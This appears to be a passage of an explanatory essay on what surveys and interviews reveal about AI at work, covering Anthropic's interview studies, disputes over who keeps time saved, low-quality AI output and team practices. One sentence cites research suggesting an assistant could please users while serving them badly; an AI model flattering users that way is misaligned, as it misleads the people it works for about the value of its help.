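The two figures also count different things, people and conversations, so both could be accurate. Suppose two people mostly work with the AI and have ten conversations a month each, while a third hands over whole tasks and has twenty. Two thirds of the people would truthfully describe their use as collaborative, but half of the conversations would be automated.

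The interviews with creative workers show a clearer conflict between what people wanted and what happened. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist said the split was 60 per cent AI and 40 per cent their own ideas. A log of who suggested what would not show that the artist had wanted to stay in control.

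### Asking what the time is for

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to a similar interview. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on 80,508 people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked each person what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude sorted the answers by their main wish. The largest group, 19 per cent, wanted to do better or more meaningful work. 14 per cent wanted help with personal growth or wellbeing, 14 per cent wanted help organising their lives, and 11 per cent wanted more free time.

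Many people first talked about productivity, then gave a different answer when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. Someone who wanted AI to handle their email, for instance, might really want more time with their family, which makes the first answer a proxy for the second. If a ward manager says she wants the rota done faster, an agent could do exactly what she asks. But if she wants to get home on time and the hospital responds by giving her a second ward's rota, the agent will not have helped her.

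Half of the interviewees mentioned saving time as a benefit, and 37 per cent of all interviewees had experienced it. About 18 per cent worried that the saving was illusory, because they had to check the AI's work or because people now expected more of them, and nearly all of them had experienced this. A freelance software engineer in France said that the balance between work and rest hadn't changed at all.

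With so many respondents, chance alone would move most of these percentages by less than half a point, but a large sample does not correct for bias in who took part. Everyone interviewed had an account and was interested enough to talk to Claude about AI, so people who had tried it and given up were largely missing. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have made the answers more positive.

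Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results. It chose the questions, its product conducted the interviews and classified the answers, and people may be more polite about an AI system when they are talking to one. It released the transcripts from the first study, with participants' consent, so that others could check its interpretation. The company also says it uses what people tell it to improve Claude. That gives users a way to influence what developers build, although they can speak only for themselves, and the company decides which of their wishes to act on. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that an assistant could please its users and still serve them badly.

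### Who keeps the time saved

Employers and employees can agree that AI saves time but disagree about who should benefit. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the study, reports that one manager complained that employees used the ten hours a week they saved to walk their dogs, while another checked every morning how much each person had done per hour. It also reports that experts were reluctant to help build systems that might replace them.

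To the manager, the dog walkers were hiding a gain that belonged to the company. But more free time is what 11 per cent of Anthropic's 80,508 interviewees most wanted from AI. The companies were all Anthropic's customers and the sample was not random, so the interviews can show that such conflicts exist but not how common they are.

Colleagues can disagree too, since AI that speeds up one person's work may give another more to read. The Tech Trenches blog post *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* describes two surveys by researchers from Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp. In the first, 40 per cent of 1,150 US desk workers said that in the past month they had received AI-generated work that looked finished but was of little use. They estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. In the second, about 53 per cent of 962 workers admitted to sending unhelpful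 or poor AI-generated work. BetterUp paid for the second survey's data and sells services to employers, so it has an interest in the problem. Still, people have little reason to admit to this falsely, and the true share of senders may be higher.

Checking all of an AI's work is often impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

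### What the best teams report

The social psychologist Ron Friedman made a similar argument in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he thinks AI speeds up individuals but slows down their teams. People have more to read and more poor work to correct, and they take on tasks they would once have skipped. They also ask the AI questions they would have asked a colleague, which weakens coordination and trust. He cites other research that found AI added more than three hours to the working week.

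His own survey, of 1,021 US knowledge workers, compared the best-performing teams with ordinary ones.

| Share of team members who say that | Best teams | Ordinary teams |
|---|---|---|
| They use AI continuously | 49% | 27% |
| They share useful prompts with colleagues | 67% | 20% |
| Their leader knows what AI is bad at | 55% | 18% |

Members of the best teams were twice as likely to say that AI had reduced their workload, and they received less AI-generated work of poor quality from colleagues. They were also about twice as likely to use AI as a thinking partner, for example by asking it to argue against their view. Like other teams, they took on tasks of doubtful value and spent too long polishing what the AI wrote, but they were three times as likely to discuss dropping AI work that wasn't worth doing. Their leaders were three times as likely to discourage using AI when it created unnecessary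 work.

On the ward, that conversation might begin when a nurse points out that the agent now sends everyone six draft rotas a month and nobody reads the first five. The manager would learn something about the team's objective that the agent's score does not measure.

The best teams in the survey used AI the most, which is a reason to doubt that heavy use alone overloads a team. The survey can't show that sharing prompts or having a well-informed leader made those teams better. A well-run team probably shares many useful things, and people who think highly of their team may also give its leader too much credit. IT之家 does not explain how Friedman measured performance. If he relied on members' own ratings, the same optimism could have influenced both those ratings and their answers about the leader. Researchers could test the advice by randomly choosing some teams to regularly discuss which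 AI work to drop, then comparing the hours that all the teams work afterwards.

### Wishes before and after experience

Surveys are a good way to learn what people want and which burdens they notice. They are much less reliable for measuring performance. Developers in METR's first trial, for example, wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret an internal survey in which Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported a 50 per cent boost in productivity.

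People can also be wrong about what they will want later. Mynavi News' *AIを使うと生産性が上がる、そして仕事量は増えるという皮肉な状況が明らかに* (2026) summarises an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees. The company did not require anyone to use AI. Those who did worked faster, took on jobs outside their specialism, and did small tasks during breaks and evenings because starting one had become so easy. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers spent more time checking it. Many employees said they noticed only afterwards how tired they had become. One had expected to save time and work less, but worked as much as before or more.

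A survey in the first month might have found these employees sincerely enthusiastic. Even a later survey might not give one clear answer. When the consultancy BCG (2026) surveyed 11,749 workers, 67 per cent of regular AI users said AI had improved their job satisfaction, while 41 per cent of workers reported a greater mental load. Whether the satisfaction is worth the load is for the workers to judge, and asking them about each separately does not reveal their judgement.

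The hospital could ask the nurses what they want from the rota agent, run it for three months, and then ask the same nurses whether they would keep it. If their answers changed, the hospital would have to ask why before giving the later ones more weight, because the nurses might have learned how the agent worked or might have grown used to worse weekends. Anthropic acknowledges that its 2025 interviews capture a single moment and can't show how early enthusiasm changes with use. In March 2026, it announced a study that would follow a small group of Claude users over time and ask whether Claude was improving their lives in the ways they wanted.
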